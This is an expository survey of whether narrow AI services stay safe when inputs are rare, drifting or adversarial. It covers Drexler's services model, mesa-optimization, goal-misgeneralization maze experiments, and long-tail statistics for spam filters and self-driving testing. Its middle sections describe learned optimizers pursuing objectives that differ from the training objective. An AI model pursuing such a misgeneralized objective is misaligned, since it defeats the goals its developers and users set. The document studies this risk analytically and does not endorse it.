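# Open-ended, long-tail and adversarial inputs and the safety of narrow AI services

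## Narrow AI services, learned heuristics and learned optimizers

A narrow AI service is an AI system that performs one bounded task for a user, such as translating a sentence or flagging a suspicious card payment, with limited computing resources and in limited time. Its safety depends partly on the inputs it receives. For example, a filter that sorts parcels by postcode and got 99.9% of them right in June will very probably do about as well in July, because the list of valid postcodes hardly changes from year to year and nobody gains when a parcel goes to the wrong town. A spam filter's task is just as small, but spammers earn money when a message gets through and rewrite their messages until some do, so the filter's accuracy in June is a much weaker guide to its accuracy in July.

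A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its developers trained it on, along with their frequencies. A model can rely on fixed rules learned in training as long as its inputs continue to follow that distribution. When the inputs change, developers may turn to models that work out each case afresh, and some AI safety researchers worry that such models lack the property that made narrow services look safe.

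### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler did the most to develop the idea of narrow services as a safer route to powerful AI, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do particular tasks and together cover whatever a general agent could do. The collection is general because one of its services is building new services. Drexler was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, of a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that has goals about the future of the world and can rewrite itself.

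In this vocabulary, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler's 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence* adds that the system does something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The usual example is translation. A better translator would know a great deal of history, chemistry and human psychology, but it would still only turn one string of text into another.

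Why should boundedness make a system safer? Much of the fear about general agents rests on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that very different final goals all favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that the thesis applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose whole job is one sentence gains nothing from controlling more computers next year. There is also an engineering argument. If developers penalize a system for the computation it uses, optimization will strip out abilities that the task does not need, much as designing for speed leaves a racing car without passenger seats. (The argument does need the penalty. A developer with computing power to spare, who starts from a large general model because one is to hand, gets less of this protection.)

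Drexler's separation of learning from competence matters most for unstable inputs. The two are easy to conflate because people learn a job by doing it, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still be an expert. In software, learning ordinarily happens during development, when developers gather data, train a model and test it. Each version they release can be "a fixed, stable software object", which they can test thoroughly beforehand and which does not change after release.

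Learning centrally is also faster. If N cars send their experience to one development centre, experience builds up N times as fast as it would for one car. If engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular car meets that error is at most about 1/N. This is Drexler's answer to rare events, and it is a good answer for hazards that occur at random across a fleet. It looks weaker for spam, because a spammer who finds a gap can send the same message to a million mailboxes within an hour, before anyone corrects the error, and then look for another gap.

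In his 2019 report, Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors, help people build dangerous agents, or begin to behave like an agent when many of them interact. He also concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The economist Robin Hanson collected several critics' views in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a single system trained end to end to outperform a collection of services at most tasks, once it became possible to build one. Hanson replied that large software has always needed a lot of internal structure and that even the best machine-learning systems still have plenty.

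That dispute is about how big services will grow, but another of Shah's objections applies to small ones too. Shah wrote that people worry about an agent "learning or planning at test time", which can happen even after conventional training if the trained system has access to external memory and can do its own planning. Drexler's model describes a service by what it does and deliberately leaves open how the software does it, so a fixed, tested, bounded product might still contain a planner.

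### Fixed rules, search and learned optimizers

A learned heuristic is a fixed rule, stored in a model's weights by training, that maps inputs to outputs without working out each case afresh. Such heuristics are enough for tic-tac-toe. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, and a player can avoid losing by following a short list of rules, such as completing a line if possible and otherwise blocking the opponent's.

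Chess is too big for a list like that, and nearly every game soon reaches positions that no training set contains. The strongest programs therefore search. They try a move, try the replies to it, score the resulting positions, and play the move that scores best. This search is a form of run-time reasoning, which is computation the deployed model does to work out a response to a particular case. The written "thinking" of recent language models is another form. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) describe it as "self-guided search" that makes a task more tractable in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*.

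In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network, with and without its search. When Leela simply played the move its network ranked highest, it rated 2292 on the Elo scale of playing strength. With 400 simulated lines of play, it rated 2858. On the usual Elo formula, the version with search should take about 96% of the points in a match between the two.

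In Leela, programmers wrote the search, and the network guides it with learned heuristics. The safety worry is about search that arises in training without anyone writing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that fits this definition is a learned optimizer, for which the paper coined the term "mesa-optimizer". The definition depends on what runs inside the model, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the optimizing.

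Run-time reasoning is broader than run-time optimization. A language model that writes out the steps of a long division before answering is reasoning at run time, but it isn't necessarily ranking candidate answers against an objective.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why training might produce a learned optimizer. When a model has to give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs, searching for an answer can work better than memorizing one for every situation. Hubinger and colleagues also argue formally that diversity favours search. They infer that learned optimizers should become less likely if developers keep tasks highly restricted, for example by building many separate services.

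Hubinger and colleagues intend this as a version of Drexler's proposal, but the two have slightly different requirements. Drexler's tasks are bounded in scope, time and resources, while the argument from diversity requires a restricted range of inputs. The parcel filter meets both requirements. The spam filter meets only the first, because its task is bounded but spammers keep inventing new kinds of messages.

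### Generalizing well without a learned optimizer

A model that copes with new inputs is not necessarily searching internally, as work on chess shows. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games, had the search engine Stockfish score the legal moves in each, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores. Their player rates every legal move with the network and picks the top one, without explicitly looking at any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people playing fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization cannot explain its performance, since almost every game contains positions that were absent from the training data.

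In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The later result shows that it is possible to train a network to approximate a search engine's judgments well in a single pass. This does not refute their guess, because a strong player with no search in its code could still have learned one in its weights.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network after removing every position that only pawn promotion can produce, such as a board with three white queens. On boards with these surplus pieces, the network still chose a legal move 97% of the time. They then ran tournaments against five weakened versions of a chess engine that uses search. The network came third of six at standard chess, fifth in Chess960,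 which shuffles the starting pieces, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, though about 96% of its moves in Horde were legal. The network's grasp of the rules carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its strategy did, while the search engines' play suffered less. Against the mostly casual players on Lichess, the network's drop in Chess960 almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that human players also rely on memorized patterns.

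The boundary between learned heuristics and learned optimizers is even less clear when we look inside a network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation in Leela's network when it plays without search. In one position where White could checkmate immediately with the queen, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Some of its internal features tracked the bishop that supports the mate, others tracked a rook that defends against it, and the computations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel. This is much more than a lookup table, but it is hard to say whether it counts as search in Hubinger's sense, and nobody could tell from the moves alone. A developer whose service handles novel inputs well has therefore learned little about whether it contains a learned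 optimizer.

### The red door

If a model does contain a learned optimizer, there are two objectives to distinguish. The training process scores the model by the base objective. The model ranks its options by its own objective (the mesa-objective), which no programmer specifies. Training only ensures that the two objectives agree well enough on the training data.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maze. An agent trains in mazes where every door happens to be red, and the base objective is

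O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

Now consider another objective:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

Reaching the door and reaching a red object earn the same score in every training maze, so training there cannot favour one objective over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the door objective walks to a blue door. An agent with the red objective walks just as skilfully to a red object, so its ability has generalized but its objective has not.

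The red door is a thought experiment, but Di Langosco and colleagues ran something close to it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, as though colour had been the point. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the test in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent could therefore find the yellow line through the red grid or through the green one. When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others trained in exactly the same way, apart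 from the random seed, still chose the gem. What looked like a preference for colour or shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of channel. (Largely, and not wholly: that choice, as the researchers measured it, accounted for a little over half of the variation between agents.)

None of this requires a learned optimizer. A simple heuristic, "move toward whatever is bright in the red grid", would produce the same choices. A learned optimizer would pursue the wrong objective more competently. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing its own objective in unfamiliar settings, because it computes its actions from that objective, whereas a heuristic might just fail there. How much harm this could do in a service with little reach is a separate question.

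### Rare, drifting and hostile inputs

The blue door can turn up for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Perhaps one door in a million was blue all along. A training set of a million doors would then contain no blue one about 37% of the time. Inputs like this form a long tail: many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a notable share. The distribution p(x) is the same in training and in use, but the training sample was too small to show all of it. Once a blue door appears and developers retrain on it, that particular failure should not recur.

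The owner of the building might instead repaint the doors over several years. The distribution, p_t(x), then depends on time but not on the agent. The distribution of parcels drifts in this way when a town grows and gets new postcodes. Developers can keep up by retraining, provided they release new versions faster than the distribution changes.

Third, someone who profits when the agent goes astray may hang red curtains in the corridors to lure it. Such an adversary chooses inputs to make the service err, so the input distribution depends on the deployed model. Retraining the agent to ignore curtains changes what the adversary tries next. Adversaries also undermine testing, because a test set drawn from last month's email contains messages that spammers wrote to beat last month's filter.

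Researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets in use. The term therefore covers both the repainted doors and the curtains, and tends to hide the difference between them. Real services usually face a mixture of shifts. An email filter must handle legitimate messages in rare languages, newsletters from shops that did not exist last year, and spam. Driving involves mostly rare cases and slow drift, but occasionally someone tries to fool the car as a prank.

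## The argument from unpredictable inputs to run-time reasoning

The worry about services such as spam filters joins Drexler's reason for trusting narrow services to Hubinger's reason for expecting learned optimizers. It has five premises:

1. A narrow service is safe partly because learned heuristics are enough when its inputs follow a stable distribution.
2. Long-tailed or adversarial inputs take that stability away.
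3. Heuristics then fail, at a cost the service's operator will not bear.
4. The operator responds by putting adaptation inside the deployed model, which then reasons or learns at run time.
5. Adaptation of this kind brings hazards that heuristics lack.

Most of this argument is empirical. An operator can measure how fast inputs change (premise 2) and what the resulting errors cost (premise 3), and the answers will differ between services. If a service handles a million cases a day, one in a thousand is unfamiliar, and it gets half of those wrong, it makes 500 errors a day. An operator would redesign the service if each error cost £10,000, but not if each cost a penny. Premise 1 is partly conceptual, since one could hold that narrow services are safe mainly because of their small reach, however they work internally. Premise 5 is also empirical, but Hubinger and colleagues defended it on theoretical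 grounds, adding that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimizers.

Premise 4 is a forecast that can be read in two ways. A developer might deliberately replace a simple classifier with a model that reasons about each case, or training might produce a model that searches without the developer intending it. The formal argument for premise 4 supports the second reading, which also leads most directly to the hazards in premise 5.

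### Hubinger's model of training and run-time effort

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits pick out one in 1,024. Good performance requires some minimum number of bits. These can be applied during training, by tuning heuristics in advance, or at run time, by having the trained model search after it receives an input.

Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation ("instances"), each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The trained model applies x bits of its own to each case, and producing a model that can do so uses up f(x) of the training budget. The remaining P − f(x) bits have to cover all N instances, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The model's own x bits need no such division, because it spends them all on the case in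 front of it. If training maximizes performance on the worst-served instance, it will choose

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −f′(x)/N + 1 = 0, or f′(x) = N. This is a maximum when each extra bit of run-time effort means giving up more training than the last. N bits of training, spread over N instances, amount to one bit in each, so run-time effort is worth adding until one more bit of it means giving up N bits of training.

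For example, if P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x², then f′(x) = 20x, and x* = N/20 as long as that is within the budget.

| N | Run-time effort x* | Training spent on search | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

At N = 1,000 the formula gives x = 50, which would require 25,000 bits. The budget limits x to 10, so all of the training goes into search and none into heuristics, as it does for any N of 200 or more. With ten instances, search improves the total by only 0.25%, and even a small overhead from running it would cancel the gain.

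### Testing the assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues say themselves that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Some of them matter a great deal.

Real cases overlap, contrary to the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. A filter that learns to flag mismatched sender addresses, for example, will catch many different scams. If a tenth of all tuning helps with every instance and only the rest has to be divided up, each instance gets (P − f(x)) × (0.1 + 0.9/N) from training. At N = 1,000, the total for each instance is 100.9 without search and about 101.15 with it. However large N becomes, training behaves as if there were fewer than ten instances. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, made a similar point about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which did well on many tasks with a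 single policy of predicting text. Adversaries reduce the benefit of overlap, since spammers look for messages that the shared heuristics miss.

The model also assumes a single round of training. If only ten of 1,000 known kinds of attack circulate in any week, and developers can spend P again each week, the relevant N is ten and search adds almost nothing. But developers have to learn of an attack before they can train on it, whereas a searching model can adjust to a new case immediately.

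In the comments, Shah objected to the assumption that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues had reasoned that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. Shah called this "blatantly false" for realistic optimizers, which rely on knowledge of their domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network is very hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, and a good optimizer has to be built to use such facts. Hubinger agreed that f would vary, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need.

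This disagreement affects the conclusion. Suppose search uses 0.1 × N × x² bits of the budget, which equals the earlier 10x² at N = 100. The best x is then 5 whether there are ten instances or 400, and above 400 the budget forces it down. Search still helps, but greater diversity no longer increases the best amount of search. Search may also require a fixed number of bits. Training usually improves a model in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If any search uses 400 bits on top of 10x², a model that searches reaches at most 8.5 at N = 100, compared with 10 without search.

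Finally, the model measures performance by the worst instance, while ordinary training minimizes average error. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of case and the most common makes up 10% of traffic. To maximize the average number of bits per case, training should put all its tuning into that one kind, and the best x is 0.5, as if N were ten. (The other kinds get no tuning only because tuning has no diminishing returns in this model.) Rare cases give training only a weak signal, so an operator worried about them has to find a way to give them more weight.

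### What run-time effort costs

The model includes the computation needed to build a system that searches but not the computation needed to run it, although Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power must cap x somewhere. For a service that handles billions of cases, running the system may take more computation than building it.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and run-time computation in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained networks with different amounts of computation and varied how much they searched before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, a tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold cut in run-time computation at the same playing strength. Jones was surprised that one could be exchanged for the other so easily, and suggested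 the same reason as in the toy model, that run-time computation has to deal with only one sample while training has to deal with the whole distribution.

Training uses compute once, however, while search uses it on every move. On Jones's figures, a tenfold increase in training compute reduces the total if running the original system over its lifetime would take more than about ten times its original training compute. This favours heuristics in a busy service. But a spam filter's training goes out of date, whereas a Hex player's does not, because the rules of Hex never change.

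A system can also combine heavy training with heavy computation at run time. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) set one limit on computation for training and another for each query. Under the query limit, a small language model can make more attempts at a question than a large one. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and eight tasks. The best use of the allowed computation was to train a much smaller model than usual on far more text and sample it many times.

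Their accuracy measure counts a question as solved if any of the attempts is right. A deployed service has to pick one attempt, so it needs a judge. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simple statistical model of this step. More attempts always reduced the error when the judge was accurate, but when the judge was bad enough, the error fell at first and then rose. They also found that the advantage of run-time effort over extra training data shrinks as the task gets harder. Both findings are a problem for premise 4, because hard cases are the reason for wanting run-time effort and an adversary would presumably try to fool the judge. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), which divides a fixed budget between training and repeated attempts in another simplified model, also favours training for as long as it keeps reducing the number of attempts that hard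 cases need.

Another drawback of learning at run time is the time it takes. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained networks on a gambling game whose rewards changed from one episode to the next. The networks learned to explore only if the rewards varied enough and the episodes were long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Otherwise, they settled on a fixed choice. A service that deals with each customer only once has very short episodes, which may not leave enough time to benefit from exploring.

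### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument, which does not need varied inputs. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. For example, storing the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes up to 1,000 bits, while a program that solves any maze stays the same length however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. *Institutional AI* (2026) still lists compression as one of three pressures toward learned optimizers, along with varied environments and tasks that need planning.

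For narrow services this is the more troubling argument, because restricting the inputs would not remove the pressure toward learned optimizers. That pressure depends on what training penalizes. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on program length to favour learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because searching takes longer than applying a ready-made heuristic. A fraud check, for example, is under pressure to reduce running time because it must answer before a card payment goes through.

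In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that description length ignores computation. The shortest sorting program, for example, is probably one that shuffles the list at random until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because they save them time. In neural network training, however, the number of steps and the amount of memory are fixed in advance, and the task is to find the parameters that perform best within those limits. Any computation used for search is then unavailable for running a better policy. Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit.

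John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov's picture of search as evaluating many candidates and returning the best was too crude. Wentworth defined search as any process that takes a wide range of problems and returns plans that solve them, and argued that good search spends most of its effort on subproblems and abstractions. Such a procedure can call itself on each subproblem, so the same compact mechanism is used many times. Vendrov added these arguments to the post's caveats.

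This dispute is only partly about terminology. Vendrov's argument counts against brute-force enumeration inside a network. Vendrov acknowledged that it counts much less against a model that represents an outcome internally and steers toward it, as a thermostat does with a temperature. Such a model could still steer toward the wrong outcome, but Vendrov guessed that, at equal ability, search would fail more catastrophically than this kind of control.

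### How far heuristics can go

Shah doubted that capable systems need search, arguing that with enough capacity and training, "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, even if adding a hand-written search would improve the result further. DeepMind and OpenAI had built strong players of the video games StarCraft and Dota without the explicit tree search used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Hubinger thought that heuristics do pretty well, some search does better, and more search does better still.

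The searchless chess players that Ruoss and colleagues trained partly support both views. In a tournament between programs, the largest network rated 274 points above one with a thirtieth of its parameters, so a larger store of heuristics did play better. But it rated only 40 points above one half its size, and about 400 below the search engine that supplied the training data. Labelling the training positions took the equivalent of about 24 years of search on a single processor, so the search had moved from run time to training. That works well for a game whose rules don't change.

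Another commenter gave Shah a counterexample, a game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the first bit decides the winner. Players can't use patterns to choose their moves, but a computer can easily try all 1,024 sequences. Shah accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of a realistic task.

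Shah pointed out that search generalizes well only if the system knows its options, can predict their consequences and can value them correctly. AlphaZero had the rules of chess. A spam filter knows its options, deliver or block, but has no such rules for predicting what the spammer will do next. It could still reason about what a message is for, and that may be very useful, but the success of tree search in board games is weak evidence that such reasoning will work.

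*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022–23 research programme, predicts that a neural network will be a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, rather than purely one or the other, and that capability will grow gradually from one model to the next. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only so many steps, and a clean search algorithm would waste them. The post compares the network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who must rely on instincts developed through years of calculation. Commenters countered with experiments in which networks, given a few examples of an unfamiliar function, predicted further values about as well as a standard optimization algorithm would. They thought a simple bag of heuristics could not explain these results.

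A mixture of lookahead and heuristics seems the most likely outcome, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found one in a chess network. The network computed solutions by looking ahead, but competing heuristics sometimes overrode them in the final choice of move. Such mixtures have both good and bad implications for premise 5. Shah suspected that they would have no single objective to go wrong, but also said they might be more dangerous than systems that do have one, for instance because their objectives could change.

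### The other responses open to an operator

Even if a service's present heuristics fail on unfamiliar inputs, the service needs run-time reasoning only if that works better than the alternatives. There are at least four alternatives, and the toy model gives a rough idea of what each would have to achieve.

Developers can retrain the model and release a new version. This works if they hear of new cases quickly and little damage occurs before the update.

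They can also restrict what the service accepts. Cutting 1,000 kinds of input to 100 raises the total per instance from 1 to 10 without any search, matching what search achieved with all 1,000. A company can do this with an expenses form, but it is harder with a public email address, which exists to receive messages from strangers.

Abstention has a similar effect on N. The service accepts the input but passes a case it cannot handle to a person or a safe default. This works only if the service recognizes that the case is unfamiliar, which is difficult when an adversary has made it look ordinary, and if the person or default is available in time.

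The last alternative is to build a larger store of heuristics with more data and training. At N = 100, raising P from 1,000 to 1,250 gives every instance 12.5 bits without search, the same amount that search provided on the original budget. At N = 1,000, reaching 12.5 bits per instance takes ten times as much training, and the training required keeps growing if an adversary keeps adding instances.

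## Long-tailed inputs: rare cases that no dataset covers

In Hubinger's model, developers can train on all N kinds of input. In practice, they can train only on the kinds they know about, and some services keep receiving kinds that no dataset contains, even when the world is not changing and nobody is trying to fool them.

### What counts as a long tail

Let p_k be the probability that the next case is an input of kind k. A sample of n independent cases misses kind k with probability (1 − p_k)^n, or about e^(−n·p_k). A million cases will almost certainly include a kind that makes up one case in 100,000, but have a 99% chance of missing one that makes up one in 100 million. For a sample of size n, the tail is the kinds of input with probabilities around 1/n or lower, and it is long if together they make up a notable share of cases. The same inputs can therefore have a long tail for a start-up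 with 10,000 examples and hardly any tail for a company with ten billion.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses the American lottery Powerball as an example of a stable distribution with a long tail. The odds are public, but a million tickets have only about a 0.3% chance of including a grand prize, so a model trained on them would probably miss the most important outcome. Monitoring for drift does not help. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that a test for distribution shift can correctly find no shift while a model's reliability depends mostly on situations with little training data.

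Rarity is also different from difficulty. A sofa on a motorway is rare, but a car that brakes for any large object in its lane will cope with it. Turning across heavy traffic is hard, but drivers do it every day. A rare case causes trouble when it differs enough from common cases that rules learned from them give the wrong answer.

Driving researchers use the term "long-tail" loosely. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of unusual scenes, treats the most frequent categories that together make up 80% of driving as normal and the rest as long-tail. Night driving counts as long-tail, because 88% of scenes took place by day. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, is much stricter. Software searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare events and picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%.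 Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. Both papers' figures describe recorded cases, and a developer also needs to know about rare cases that are absent from the logs.

### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next case will be of a kind that the sample does not contain. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate it while working at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size.

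For example, suppose a company logs 200 objects lying in the road: 90 cardboard boxes, 60 pieces of tyre, 30 branches, 8 ladders and 12 other things that each appeared once. The estimated missing mass is 12/200, so about 6% of future objects will be of some new kind. This works because an object picked at random from the 200 would have been new, had it arrived last, only if it was one of the 12.

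*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for this estimate that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 36 percentage points for 200 cases and half a percentage point for a million. The estimate is usually more accurate than that, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that it converges to the true value for power-law tails, the kind that matter here. But even half a percentage point is a wide margin if the operator is worried about failures that happen once in a million cases.

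The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues generalize missing mass by treating a kind as uncovered if it has fewer than some minimum number of examples. When they grouped 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, about 95% of the admissions fell into groups of fewer than five. The sample is tiny, and codes that differ only in the fourth character may call for much the same treatment. The researchers also divided motion-sensor recordings into 14 kinds by activity alone, and into 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The uncovered share was higher with 78 kinds, although the recordings were the same.

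### How slowly more data helps

Suppose p_k is proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1 so that the probabilities can add up to 1. A sample of n cases will probably include the kinds for which n·p_k is above 1, which means roughly the first n^(1/a) kinds. The kinds beyond any point K have a total probability proportional to K^(−(a−1)). Putting K = n^(1/a) gives

missing mass ≈ constant × n^(−(a−1)/a).

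A developer therefore needs 10^(a/(a−1)) times as much data to cut the missing mass tenfold. This is 100 times as much at a = 2 and a million times at a = 1.2.

| Sample size | Missing mass, a = 2 | Missing mass, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 24% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 11% |
| 100 million | 0.007% | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00007% | 1.1% |

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this rule for a learner that only memorizes, so it succeeds on kinds of input it has seen and fails on all others. Such a learner does very well when there is no long tail. With 1,000 equally common kinds, for example, its error falls to about 0.005% after 10,000 examples.

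A learner that picks up general rules can still be subject to the power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies this with artificial data from a grammar, in which a label expands into symbols through several layers of rules, some of them rare. When networks had to recover the label, their error eventually fell with the same exponent as Hutter's, because they still had to see enough examples of each rare rule. For next-symbol prediction, the exponent depended instead on the grammar's layers, not on the tail. Spam filters and fraud checks are classifiers, so the first, more pessimistic result is more relevant to them, to the extent that their inputs resemble an artificial grammar.

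### How many miles would be enough

Even a developer who has covered most of the tail has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much test driving this would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has the same rate, its chance of getting through any one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles is R^n. To claim with confidence C that the car is at least this safe, testers need n large enough that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a death by then with probability C:

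C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 95%, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, estimating their rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

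The calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody would build such a car without many other reasons to trust it, and that these should count too, but accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, so strictly it applies only to one version of the software on one mixture of roads.

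### Koopman's ceiling

Kalra and Paddock's figures are the same whether deaths have one cause or 100,000, but the number of causes matters when engineers try to fix them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both cars then drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every surprise that comes up.

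The first car encounters each of its surprises about ten times, so the engineers may be able to fix them all. The second encounters only about 1% of its surprises, and after all the repairs it still has a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Halving its rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing, even if every repair worked.

Each car meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, so their failure counts look alike. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that a car's next surprise will be new from the share of its surprises that have occurred exactly once. Almost none of the first car's surprises will have occurred exactly once, so its estimate is close to zero. About 990 of the second car's will have, so its estimate is 99%. A company that publishes only its failure rate omits this estimate, which shows whether fixing failures one by one can work.

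Koopman called this limit the "heavy tail ceiling". In his summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he claimed only that a heavy tail could defeat a process of driving until something fails and then fixing it, and a slide about the real world had a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is more pessimistic in a more recent essay, where he doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, partly because retraining does not always fix a known case and partly because ordinary things can combine in new ways. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

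Ten features of a scene with four possible values each give about a million combinations. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, concludes that patching one rare problem will not fix the others. That is true if a system needs a separate rule for each combination, but one that could work out why the worker is holding the sign might handle many combinations without having seen any of them. This is the strongest argument for run-time reasoning about a long tail.

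### Memory or reasoning

Training on long-tailed data might produce a better memory rather than such reasoning. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a good learner should memorize even examples that look useless. Suppose a dataset of n examples contains a single picture of an unusual kind of bird. If that kind has a frequency of around 1/n, more are likely to appear, and remembering the label will help. If it is far rarer, remembering the label will hardly help at all. The learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so it has to memorize the label in both cases to get the benefit in the first.

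Feldman counts a label as memorized if a model usually predicts it correctly when its example is in the training data and usually gets it wrong when that example is left out. In one worked case, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fits the data poorly has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels. In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from image datasets made models trained on them significantly less accurate.

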